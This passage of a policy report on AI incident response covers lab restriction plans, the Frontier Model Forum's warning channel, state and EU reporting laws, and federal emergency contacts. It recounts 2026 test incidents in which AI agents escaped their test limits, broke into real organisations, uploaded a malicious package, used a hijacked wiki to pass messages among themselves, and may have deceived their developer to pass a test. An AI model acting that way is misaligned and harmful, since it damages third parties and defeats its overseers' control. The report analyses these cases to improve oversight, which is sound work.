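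The plan offers five kinds of restriction, which a lab can combine: blocking certain users, limiting how often people use the model, removing abilities or features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. The wider the restriction, the more people the lab has to tell, because a hospital or power company may depend on the model and need time to replace it. The plan therefore recommends that labs agree on possible restrictions with customers in advance and prepare fallbacks.

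The process has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. During preparation, the lab decides what will trigger a restriction and who can order one. During execution, it informs authorities and customers, and during recovery it repairs the model and restores service. Labs have reasons to hesitate, since a restriction can lose them money and damage their reputation while competitors carry on. The process doesn't work for a model whose weights the developer has published, or for a stolen copy.

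Companies were slow to adopt such plans. More than a year later, a Tech Policy Press (2024) article found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked clear, detailed plans for incidents after release. Anthropic had promised procedures for severe cases in which users defeated a model's safeguards, but gave no details.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate their plan with an imaginary company that raises its limit on requests per hour. Journalists then discover that people are using AI agents built on its model to destabilise a small country, and other agents turn out to be stealing secrets about American computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in critical services. It emails its customers, calls the critical ones it had not approved in advance, and informs CISA, the Frontier Model Forum and any AI regulator. It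 doesn't contact the small country's government or the chip companies, although both are under attack.

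## How do AI labs warn one another?

If Anthropic closes a hacker's account, the hacker can open one with OpenAI the same afternoon. A mistake in one lab's test environment may also exist at other labs, particularly if the same contractor set up their environments. Other labs therefore often need a warning almost as soon as the victims do. Since March 2025, six companies have had an agreement for sending one another such warnings.

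### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The six companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, which launched in July 2023. In *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum describes the exchange as voluntary and open only to members. The exchange covers three kinds of information. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

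| Category | What it covers | What an urgent message might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) | A prompt that defeats one lab's safeguards and may defeat others' |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Network addresses that a thief used while copying weights |
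| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including weapons development, hacking and acting autonomously | Evidence that a new model can get past a common test control |

Control incidents don't fit neatly into these categories. The threats category covers attacks on the model, so a lab whose agent has broken into another company would have to report the break-in as a vulnerability or a capability of concern. The published categories seem broad enough to allow that, but an engineer working at night might not be sure that the agreement applies.

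The Forum's issue brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses of what members share. For example, a recipient may use a warning to improve its monitoring, test its models or fix weaknesses in its own systems, but only for safety and security. The list also includes preparing response plans for future incidents.

Less is public about how a warning gets from one company to the others. In an early trial, the Forum used Anthropic's published jailbreaks and OpenAI's misuse reports, and helped notify researchers doing similar work at the other firms. It has since built what it calls legal and technical infrastructure for confidential exchange. But it doesn't appear to have published who receives an urgent message, how soon they have to read it, or whether anyone is on duty at weekends. These details matter because a thief with a fast connection can copy a large model in about two hours. The Forum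 may have good private arrangements, but outsiders can't check them.

The agreement doesn't require members to share anything, and the Forum "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting", according to its slides for the NIST workshop. A lab that has told the Forum about an incident may still have to report it to a regulator, and it still has to warn the victim.

The Forum wants to keep sharing separate from reporting because, its brief argues, companies would share less if taking part exposed them to reporting requirements. This argument is persuasive when a lab's researchers have found a weakness in their own model, but less so when an agent has broken into someone else's server, because any duty to report should then depend on the break-in and not on which competitors the lab has told.

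### What members have shared

In a February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum said members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said they had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, meaning questions about biology or hacking that a defender or an attacker might ask.

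The update gives no figures on the agreement's use. A few months earlier, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had described the details of the agreement's implementation and use as unclear. They were still unclear in June, when the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) reports that the Forum has allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations, but does not give the number of warnings its members have sent.

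Outsiders therefore have only the Forum's word that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements." The Forum could publish useful statistics without revealing any secrets, such as the typical time before a recipient acts on an urgent message. A count of messages might be a poor measure, since Meserole told Congress that channels should prioritize useful signals over volume.

In November 2026 the Forum proposed a common severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale takes into account how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The software industry has long rated security flaws in a similar way. A shared scale could help recipients decide how quickly to respond to a warning.

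### Warnings about distillation

The best-known use of the channel is against distillation, the copying of a model through its outputs. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three labs were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

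The same article describes the accusations behind this. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether it had improperly taken large amounts of data from OpenAI's models. In a February 2026 memo, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still distilling US models to build its next chatbot, using increasingly sophisticated methods. An anonymous source said US officials estimate that such distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in profit a year. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, so its memo isn't neutral evidence. Distillation is common and often legitimate, for example when a lab makes a smaller version of its own model.

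It makes sense for labs to share warnings about model copying because someone copying several models can spread the requests over many accounts at different labs, so each lab sees only part of the pattern. If one lab notices that a group of accounts uses the same network addresses, the others can search for those addresses too.

All the labs also lose money to distillation, so they have a commercial reason to cooperate against it. A lab whose own agent has misbehaved has a reason to stay quiet, because a warning would reveal an embarrassing failure to its competitors. Cooperation on distillation is therefore only weak evidence that labs would share bad news about themselves.

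### Did the channel help in summer 2026?

Anthropic searched its own test records after OpenAI's 21 July announcement about Hugging Face. Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July after finding suspicious transcripts, and had found all three break-ins by the next day. On 27 July, about three days later, it notified the contractor Irregular, which was involved in the tests, and two of the affected organisations, neither of which had noticed anything. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings on 30 July.

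The warning that prompted this search seems to have reached Anthropic through OpenAI's public announcement. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) and Gold's *Anthropic said its AI models hacked into other companies’ systems during testing* (2026) both describe the search as a response to that announcement. Neither company appears to have mentioned a private warning. There may have been one, but OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, so a private message about the breach could have saved Anthropic about a day at most.

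A warning earlier in July could have helped much more. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog about the software flaw its agents had used. If OpenAI had also warned the other Forum members that day, Anthropic could have begun its review 15 days sooner. The review took three days to find the break-ins, and the oldest dated from April, so Anthropic might have discovered at least that one before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

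Such a message would have suited the agreement well, since the Forum's brief recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and other early signs of trouble. But a channel between companies doesn't help when a warning stalls inside one of them, as this one had at OpenAI.

Irregular might have been able to warn other labs too, because it worked with several. An evaluator that finds an unintended internet connection in one client's tests should check its other clients' tests the same day. A clause in its contracts could let it warn the other clients without naming the first.

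Anthropic publicly urged other labs to do similar reviews. A public appeal reaches companies outside the Forum, and this one gave attackers little they could use. But it doesn't seem to have led to fast disclosure. In November, CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that OpenAI and other firms had since disclosed more incidents, often weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found the problem.

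### Antitrust law, trade secrets and liability

Antitrust law also gives labs a reason to hesitate. It restricts agreements between competitors that could raise prices or limit what customers can buy. A lab that tells a rival about a stolen password is unlikely to get into trouble. An agreement between the two labs to hold back new models until both had fixed a problem would be riskier, because customers would have to wait for both products.

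Distillation is a harder case because the labs are exchanging information about users who may be building cheaper competing products, and a company they all refused to serve could accuse them of a boycott. The Forum says its infrastructure ensures compliance with antitrust law. But more than a year after the members signed, Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what they may share, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

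He asked for similar guidance on export controls. Under US law, sending certain technical information abroad or showing it to a foreign employee can count as an export. Google DeepMind is based in London and every large lab employs people from many countries, so a lawyer might have to approve a detailed warning before it is sent. Labs could agree in advance on a short form, already cleared by their lawyers, for sharing network addresses, times and a description of the problem.

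Trade secrets are easier to protect. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers tell one another about risks, harms and safeguards, but share details of how they build their models only with the government. It acknowledges that these categories overlap, because a method that makes a model safer may also make it a better product. Most urgent warnings needn't include such methods. For example, Anthropic could check whether its own agents had been on the internet without knowing how OpenAI trained its agents.

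The third worry is liability, because a warning is a dated record of what the lab knew. The simplest protection is to tell the victim first. If a lab tells its competitors on Monday and the victim on Friday, the victim's lawyers will ask why it waited four days.

### Is the 2015 information-sharing law still in force?

The main US law on sharing information about cyberattacks is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from some lawsuits when they share signs of an attack with one another or with the government. It also exempts this sharing between companies from antitrust law, and lets companies share with the government without losing trade-secret protection. According to CNA, the Act also allows defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

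The Act is in force only until 11 December 2026. It lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, before Congress extended it for short periods, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The main obstacle to a long renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants the renewal to include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

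The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, add a definition of AI and require the government to be able to share threat information in real time. On 1 November, 35 business associations wrote to Congress urging it to keep the extension, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate had not begun debating its own version by then because a vote to start debate had failed in July.

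If the Act lapsed again, labs could still warn one another, but they would have to rely on their contracts and their lawyers' view of the risk, which could delay warnings by hours in an emergency. A lapse would also have effects beyond the Forum. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the Trump administration's approach to AI threats relies heavily on voluntary cooperation under this law.

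Even while it is in force, the Act may not cover everything the Forum's members share. It clearly suits the network addresses of someone stealing weights, but it is a worse fit for a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen, because that isn't an attack on a computer system in the usual sense. The Act's definition of a threat also leaves out conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, which may exclude some distillation. Its protection from lawsuits applies only to the sharing itself, so a lab that warned Hugging Face promptly could still be sued over the break-in.

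### Labs and platforms outside the Forum

The Forum's six members don't include xAI, which makes the Grok models, or any Chinese lab. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on this. Chinese labs would still be difficult to include, because the channel's best-known use is directed at some of them.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It could set a standard for warnings between labs, but it would start with fewer companies than the Forum has.

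Kolt and colleagues propose a rule of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. This discourages free-riding and is reasonable for research findings, but it would be a mistake for urgent warnings. A lab that has never contributed may be running the same faulty test as everyone else, and its agents could harm other people if it isn't warned.

Smaller platforms have even less access, although they often see attacks first. If Hugging Face could have asked every lab at once on 16 July whose agent had attacked it, OpenAI might have searched its records up to four days sooner.

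PyPI, the public registry for Python software, had a similar problem. During one of the tests that Anthropic later reviewed, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package there. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real systems, according to Hamit. The registry had no obvious reason to suspect an AI lab, and Anthropic found the package only when it read its own records in July. If platforms could send suspicious files to a desk shared by the labs, the labs would discover some incidents much sooner.

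### ISACs and the missing AI-ISAC

Other industries solve part of this problem with information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which banks, hospitals, power companies and others have set up since the late 1990s. Typically, a member that spots an attack sends the details to its centre. Analysts check the details, remove the member's name if asked, mark how widely recipients may share the warning, and send it to the other members. A small hospital can therefore learn from an attack that a large one has already investigated. Some of the larger centres have staff on duty day and night.

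In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to spread warnings about AI security threats. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the job to Homeland Security, the White House's cyber office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In February 2026, a senior CISA official, Nick Andersen, called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The government doesn't appear to have opened the AI-ISAC since.

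An organisation with the same name already exists. It announced its launch at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida in a press release, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). It is very unlikely to be the centre in the Action Plan, because Andersen still described that one as unfinished more than three months later.

| Channel | Who takes part | What it carries | State in November 2026 |
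|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities of leading models | Running, with no public figures on use |
| Sector ISACs | Companies in one industry | Signs of attacks and software flaws | Running |
| Government AI-ISAC | Meant to serve critical industries | AI security threats | Apparently not open |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers, operators of critical services, US agencies | Software flaws that AI has found | Starting up |

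Gold Eagle is a federal clearinghouse that checks reports of software flaws, removes duplicates and passes the remaining reports to the companies that can fix the flaws, as Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains. It would suit a warning like the one OpenAI sent to JFrog. It is less suitable for telling a company that an agent is inside its network, because the agent may have used only a weak password and no software flaw. Industry groups say the clearinghouse also depends on the 2015 Act.

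Not everyone wants a new centre. The information technology industry's own ISAC argues for using the existing ones in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, and Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions. Both speak for existing channels, so they have an interest in this answer, but the slow progress of the AI-ISAC supports them. (Others want the government to do more, including Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, who proposes an AI threat fusion centre.)

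Each existing ISAC serves only one industry. In 2026 AI agents reached a software host, a health agency and a police department, and no single ISAC would have covered all three. The Forum could staff a desk to pass its members' warnings to the right ISACs and take questions from them. This wouldn't require a new institution, but members would have to allow some warnings to be shared outside the group.

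## What must a lab report by law, and how fast?

Labs choose whether to warn one another, but three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require them to report serious incidents. As of December 2026, the California and EU laws are in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has not passed an equivalent law, although the SI Force has demanded that labs disclose incidents.

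None of these laws requires a lab to tell the victim. The three state laws also don't require a lab to report the theft of its model unless someone dies or is injured as a result.

### The four AI laws

The state duties come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. In the EU, the AI Act sets out the duty in general terms, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) adds deadlines for the labs that sign it. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.)

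| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same | The same | A "serious incident" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
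| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority | The same | The same | No separate deadline |
| Contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | The same | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model and its role, the lab's response, advice to the authorities |
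| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

The state laws cover anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to report. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent.

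Labs don't have to follow the EU Code. They can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025. A lab that doesn't sign must still report, but its only deadline is "without undue delay", the Act's wording as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Labs that sign must also update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

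### When the clock starts

All these deadlines start when a lab learns of an incident, so they don't limit how long the lab can take to detect it. Detection took 72 of the 81 days that passed before Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip. A lab that rarely searches its records will also find few incidents to report.

The laws differ on how certain a lab must be before it has to report. California's deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, and a lab could argue that it hasn't discovered one until it has confirmed the facts. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when the lab knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Under the EU Code, the clock starts when the lab becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the lab must report even if it only suspects, "with reasonable likelihood", that the model caused the harm.

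The difference would matter in a case like the Medicare breach, where OpenAI said its notice was slow because it was validating the facts. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. If a 72-hour rule based on reasonable belief had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 15 August, 26 days before it emailed Services Australia. But that report would have gone to an American regulator, which might not have told Australia.

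### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three state laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, with four categories:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.
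3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the deception.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. This also weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Suppose a lab learns that a thief plans to use its stolen model to attack a hospital. Read literally, the rule doesn't apply, because the theft hasn't injured anyone and so isn't yet a critical safety incident. Any responsible lab would call the police anyway, and a court might read the rule more broadly, but lawmakers could easily have written it to cover this case.

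### General cyber rules that can cover labs

Three older sets of rules require companies in many industries to report cyber incidents, and some AI labs fall under them.

| | US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | US critical-infrastructure reporting rule | EU's NIS2 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors in a listed company | A substantial cyber incident at a critical-infrastructure company | A significant incident at a company in a listed industry, such as cloud computing |
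| Recipient | The public, through a filing | CISA | National cyber authority or response team |
| Deadline | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, a month for a final report |
| Contents | Nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business | What happened, the weaknesses involved and the attacker's methods | Suspected cause and effects abroad, then severity and technical traces |
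| Penalty | Depends on the enforcement case | A subpoena, then court action | Fines that can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most important companies |
| In force | December 2023 | When CISA's final rule takes effect | National laws, due by October 2024 |

The SEC rule applies to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta, but not to privately held labs. Congress set the 72-hour limit for critical infrastructure in 2022 but left CISA to decide which companies it covers. CISA postponed its final rule from October 2025 to May 2026. CISA's 2024 proposal would probably cover a large lab as part of the information technology industry. EU member states apply NIS2 through their own laws, so a lab's duties depend on its services and on where in the EU it is established.

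Privacy laws also require a company to notify people if it loses their personal data. But if a lab's agent breaks into someone else's server, the duty to notify them usually falls on the server's owner, who may not know about the break-in.

### If someone copies the weights and nobody is hurt

Suppose the thief who uses an employee's password to copy an unreleased model gets the whole file, and that nobody has been hurt when the lab finds out.

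Three of the four categories in the state laws require actual harm, as *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out. The copying meets the first half of the theft category, but that category also requires death or bodily injury. No catastrophic harm has occurred, and nobody has lost control of a model in a way that caused injury. The deception category doesn't apply either, because a person did the deceiving.

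Copying the weights is also hard to count as catastrophic property damage. The statutes include intangible property, such as weights, and damage above $1 billion can count as catastrophic, but it has to come from something the model does, and here a person copied the file. The case for counting it would be stronger if the model had copied its own weights out of the lab, since it would then be evading its developer's control. Even then, the lab would have to show a loss of more than $1 billion despite still having its own copy of the file.

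The EU Code is much stricter on theft. It lists exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach and gives labs five days to report one. Its definition of exfiltration covers unauthorised "access or transfer" of weights or associated assets from secure storage, by a person or by the model itself, so a break-in where the intruder opened the files but copied nothing would also count.

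A lab could still argue that a data theft without further harm isn't a serious incident. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't mention stolen data, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority in a conflict. The argument would be weak for a lab that had signed the Code, which sets a specific deadline for reporting exfiltration, but it might work better for one that hadn't.

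| Rule | Must the lab report this theft? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No | None |
| EU Code, if the lab has signed | Yes | 5 days |
| EU AI Act, if it hasn't | Arguable | "Without undue delay" |
| SEC | Only if the lab is a listed company and the theft matters to investors | 4 business days after deciding that it does |
| US critical-infrastructure rule | Probably, if the final rule is in force and covers the lab | 72 hours |
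| NIS2 | Only if the lab is in a listed industry and the theft could cause severe disruption or loss | 24 hours |

An American lab that had signed the Code would therefore have to report the theft to Brussels within five days but wouldn't have to report it to California. If the thief later used the model to injure someone, the California duty would begin only when the lab discovered the connection, which might happen months later or never.

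The California Legislature wrote a broader definition into the part of the same bill that protects whistleblowers. It counts a theft of weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property", even if no one is injured, but it only helps determine which employees are protected. An engineer on the security team could tell the Attorney General about a theft that her employer did not have to report, provided she reasonably believed it showed a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

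### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, California had the only state law in force. The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the law's deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined that category's conditions one at a time.

They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since the agents got past its restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information. But the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and no public information at the time showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably didn't apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability and hadn't planned an attack on a real company.

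They considered the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. The breach did little financial damage and came nowhere near causing mass injury, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat. But that condition concerns what an incident shows about future risk, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. An agent attacking a company without instructions is at least some evidence of that risk. A cautious lawyer could have advised OpenAI to report the breach.

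California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. A lab that reads the law narrowly can now cite the officials' view.

A duty to report wouldn't have made OpenAI disclose this incident any faster. The company linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and told the public on 21 July, while California's deadline would have been 4 August. A duty would have mattered more for the incidents that labs took weeks to disclose, but most of those incidents did even less damage and would be harder to fit into the four categories.

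OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, GovAI reports. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a European Commission official as saying that both labs informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public. The article is a weak source, but if it is right, OpenAI told the Commission by 21 July, well within the Code's five-day deadline.

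The EU duty may not apply when a lab is only testing a model. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. One of the two OpenAI models involved was unreleased, so the company might have had grounds to say nothing about that model. A lab's most capable models are often unreleased, and the lab may test them with fewer safeguards, so this exemption could cover some of the most dangerous incidents.

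OpenAI has filed another report with the Commission, about a disused German wiki that its agents took over and used to pass messages to one another. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the takeover happened in the spring. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it, so outsiders can't tell whether it was on time.

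### What officials learn, and whom they can tell

A lab could satisfy the state reporting rules with a few sentences. Arnold and Llerena list what such a report would leave out, including how hard it was for the agents to get past the lab's restrictions, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how quickly the lab alerted the people affected. The EU Code calls for much more, including an eventual root cause analysis.

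The EU Code and the state laws all require the date of the incident, but not specifically the date of detection or the date the lab told the victim. Officials could collect these reports for years and still might not know which of the three intervals was slow. Adding those two dates to the forms would take labs almost no extra work and would let regulators compare the intervals.

The state laws let officials share reports with other parts of government, but contain no provision for sharing them with victims or other labs. They also exempt the reports from public-records requests. California is due to publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. These summaries might help a lab plan the next year's tests, but they would arrive far too late to help anyone under attack.

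New York and Illinois will require each large developer to give the state three contacts who can answer officials' questions. Both states will publish lists of the developers without the contact details, so a company that finds an AI agent on its servers will be able to look up which labs have registered, but not whom to call.

The state laws could still protect victims indirectly. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they respond to critical safety incidents, and they can be fined for breaking it. If a lab promised in its framework to warn victims within a day, the state could enforce that promise, which may discourage labs from making one.

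### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief argues that the present rules don't reliably ensure that governments hear about incidents like those of 2026, or that other labs learn from them. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
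4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent caused an incident.
5. Specify which data labs must preserve.
6. Test a safe harbour to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require labs to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and spread the lessons across the industry.

Extending the reporting duty to tests and internal use would do the most to close the gap in the EU, where the law exempts testing before release. The state laws already cover internal use, but their harm conditions exclude most incidents. Requiring labs to report near misses would help there, since a theft that hasn't injured anyone could count as one. Arnold and Llerena recommend a more direct solution: making theft and loss of control reportable even without harm.

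Better attribution would also speed up private warnings. If every agent had carried an identifier that its lab could recognise, Hugging Face might have learned before 20 July whose agents had attacked it. An attacker could remove or forge the identifier, so it would work best for agents that their own labs had lost control of.

None of the seven would require a lab to warn the victim. This is a serious omission because investigations and preserved data help mainly after the damage is done. A rule could require a lab to contact anyone whose systems its agent had entered as soon as it reasonably believed this had happened, and to tell the regulator when it had done so.

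### The case against broader duties

Near misses may be very common. OpenAI was reviewing tens of thousands of events in September. Suppose a lab reviewed 20,000 events and 5% of them were near misses. It would send the regulator 1,000 reports. An official who spent half a day on each would need 500 working days, about two years, and could easily miss a report of a real emergency.

Reporting can also distract the people trying to stop an incident, because the engineers who understand it best have to help write the report. A lab might need to file reports with three states and the EU, each with its own form and deadline. The state laws reduce this burden by letting a lab follow an equivalent federal rule instead, if state officials have approved one.

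A badly designed reporting duty may discourage labs from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger a report, a company has an incentive to skip the assessment or do it less rigorously. They recommend minimum requirements for assessments. Labs also worry that a report will help someone sue them, although act legal says the European Commission has stated that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

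Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, attributes the recent testing failures to faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. On that view, better basic security would do more good than a large new category of AI reports. But Thallam still thinks Congress could plausibly create an incident-reporting regime. Reporting would complement the standards by showing which labs hadn't met them.

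The concern about volume is strong for near misses but weak for actual intrusions. Of the episodes labs disclosed between July and October 2026, about four a month reached an outside party. A small office could handle these even if the true number were several times higher.

Near misses could go into a periodic summary instead, as Arnold and Llerena favour for many less urgent matters. The state laws already require large developers to send summaries of certain risk assessments, by default every three months, and near misses could be added to those. For the few incidents that need a fast response, Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could send a short notice first if a full report would hinder containing the damage.

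### What may change next

On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for new AI safety legislation. They include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to Varona (2026) in Law360. Governor Gavin Newsom has issued Executive Order N-9-26, but an executive order can't change the definitions in a statute. The California Legislature would have to amend SB 53 to make theft reportable without an injury. SB 53 requires a yearly review of some of its definitions, but not of "critical safety incident".

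New York has more flexibility because its new office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, including more information after a critical safety incident. The office could ask when the incident was detected and when victims were notified, but it is less clear whether it could change which incidents count.

Anthropic has shared a draft bill in Congress that would set national rules for the largest developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Labs would report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and would have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks. The department could ask a federal judge to block a model only if the model might soon cause harm on the scale that the state laws call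 catastrophic.

Giving evaluators their own duty to report is a good idea, because the government wouldn't have to rely entirely on what a lab reports about itself. The duty could also settle who reports when a lab and a contractor such as Irregular each assume the other is watching.

The bill would override some state laws on incident reporting, which would spare labs from filing in several states. But it uses language from California's AI legislation. If it also used that legislation's definition of a critical safety incident, a lab would not have to report a theft of model weights to the Department of Commerce unless someone was hurt, and the states might no longer be able to require a report.

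## How do labs reach the US government in an emergency?

AI labs have no single federal contact for emergencies such as someone stealing their model weights or one of their own agents getting inside a hospital's network, and no federal law designates one. The SI Force began designing a reporting process in October 2026 but doesn't appear to have published it by early December. Until it does, a lab has to choose among several agencies that can each handle part of the emergency.

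### Which office can do what

| Office | What it can do in an emergency | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investigate, ask courts for warrants and seizures, warn others the same attacker may target | Can do little about an agent that the lab itself lost control of |
| CISA, including its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) | Help victims contain an attack, warn organisations the lab doesn't know | Can't arrest anyone or seize a server |
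| NSA's AI Security Center | Advise on defences, draw on intelligence about foreign states | Much of what the NSA knows is secret |
| CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre (formerly CAISI) | Test what a stolen or misused model can do | Small, with no power to enforce anything |

PPD-41, a 2016 presidential directive, divides the government's work after a serious cyberattack. The FBI leads the pursuit of the attacker, and CISA leads the help for the victim. Each should pass reports on to the other, so a lab can contact either one.

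In the imagined theft, the chief executive called the FBI first, which was a good choice because there was a thief to find and perhaps a server to seize. After a control incident, there is often nobody to pursue, so CISA would be the better first call. It works with companies and public bodies across the country and may know who at the victim organization can disconnect a machine. The lab's lawyers may worry that the FBI will treat the lab as a suspect, which is a reason to have a lawyer on the call but a poor reason to delay it.

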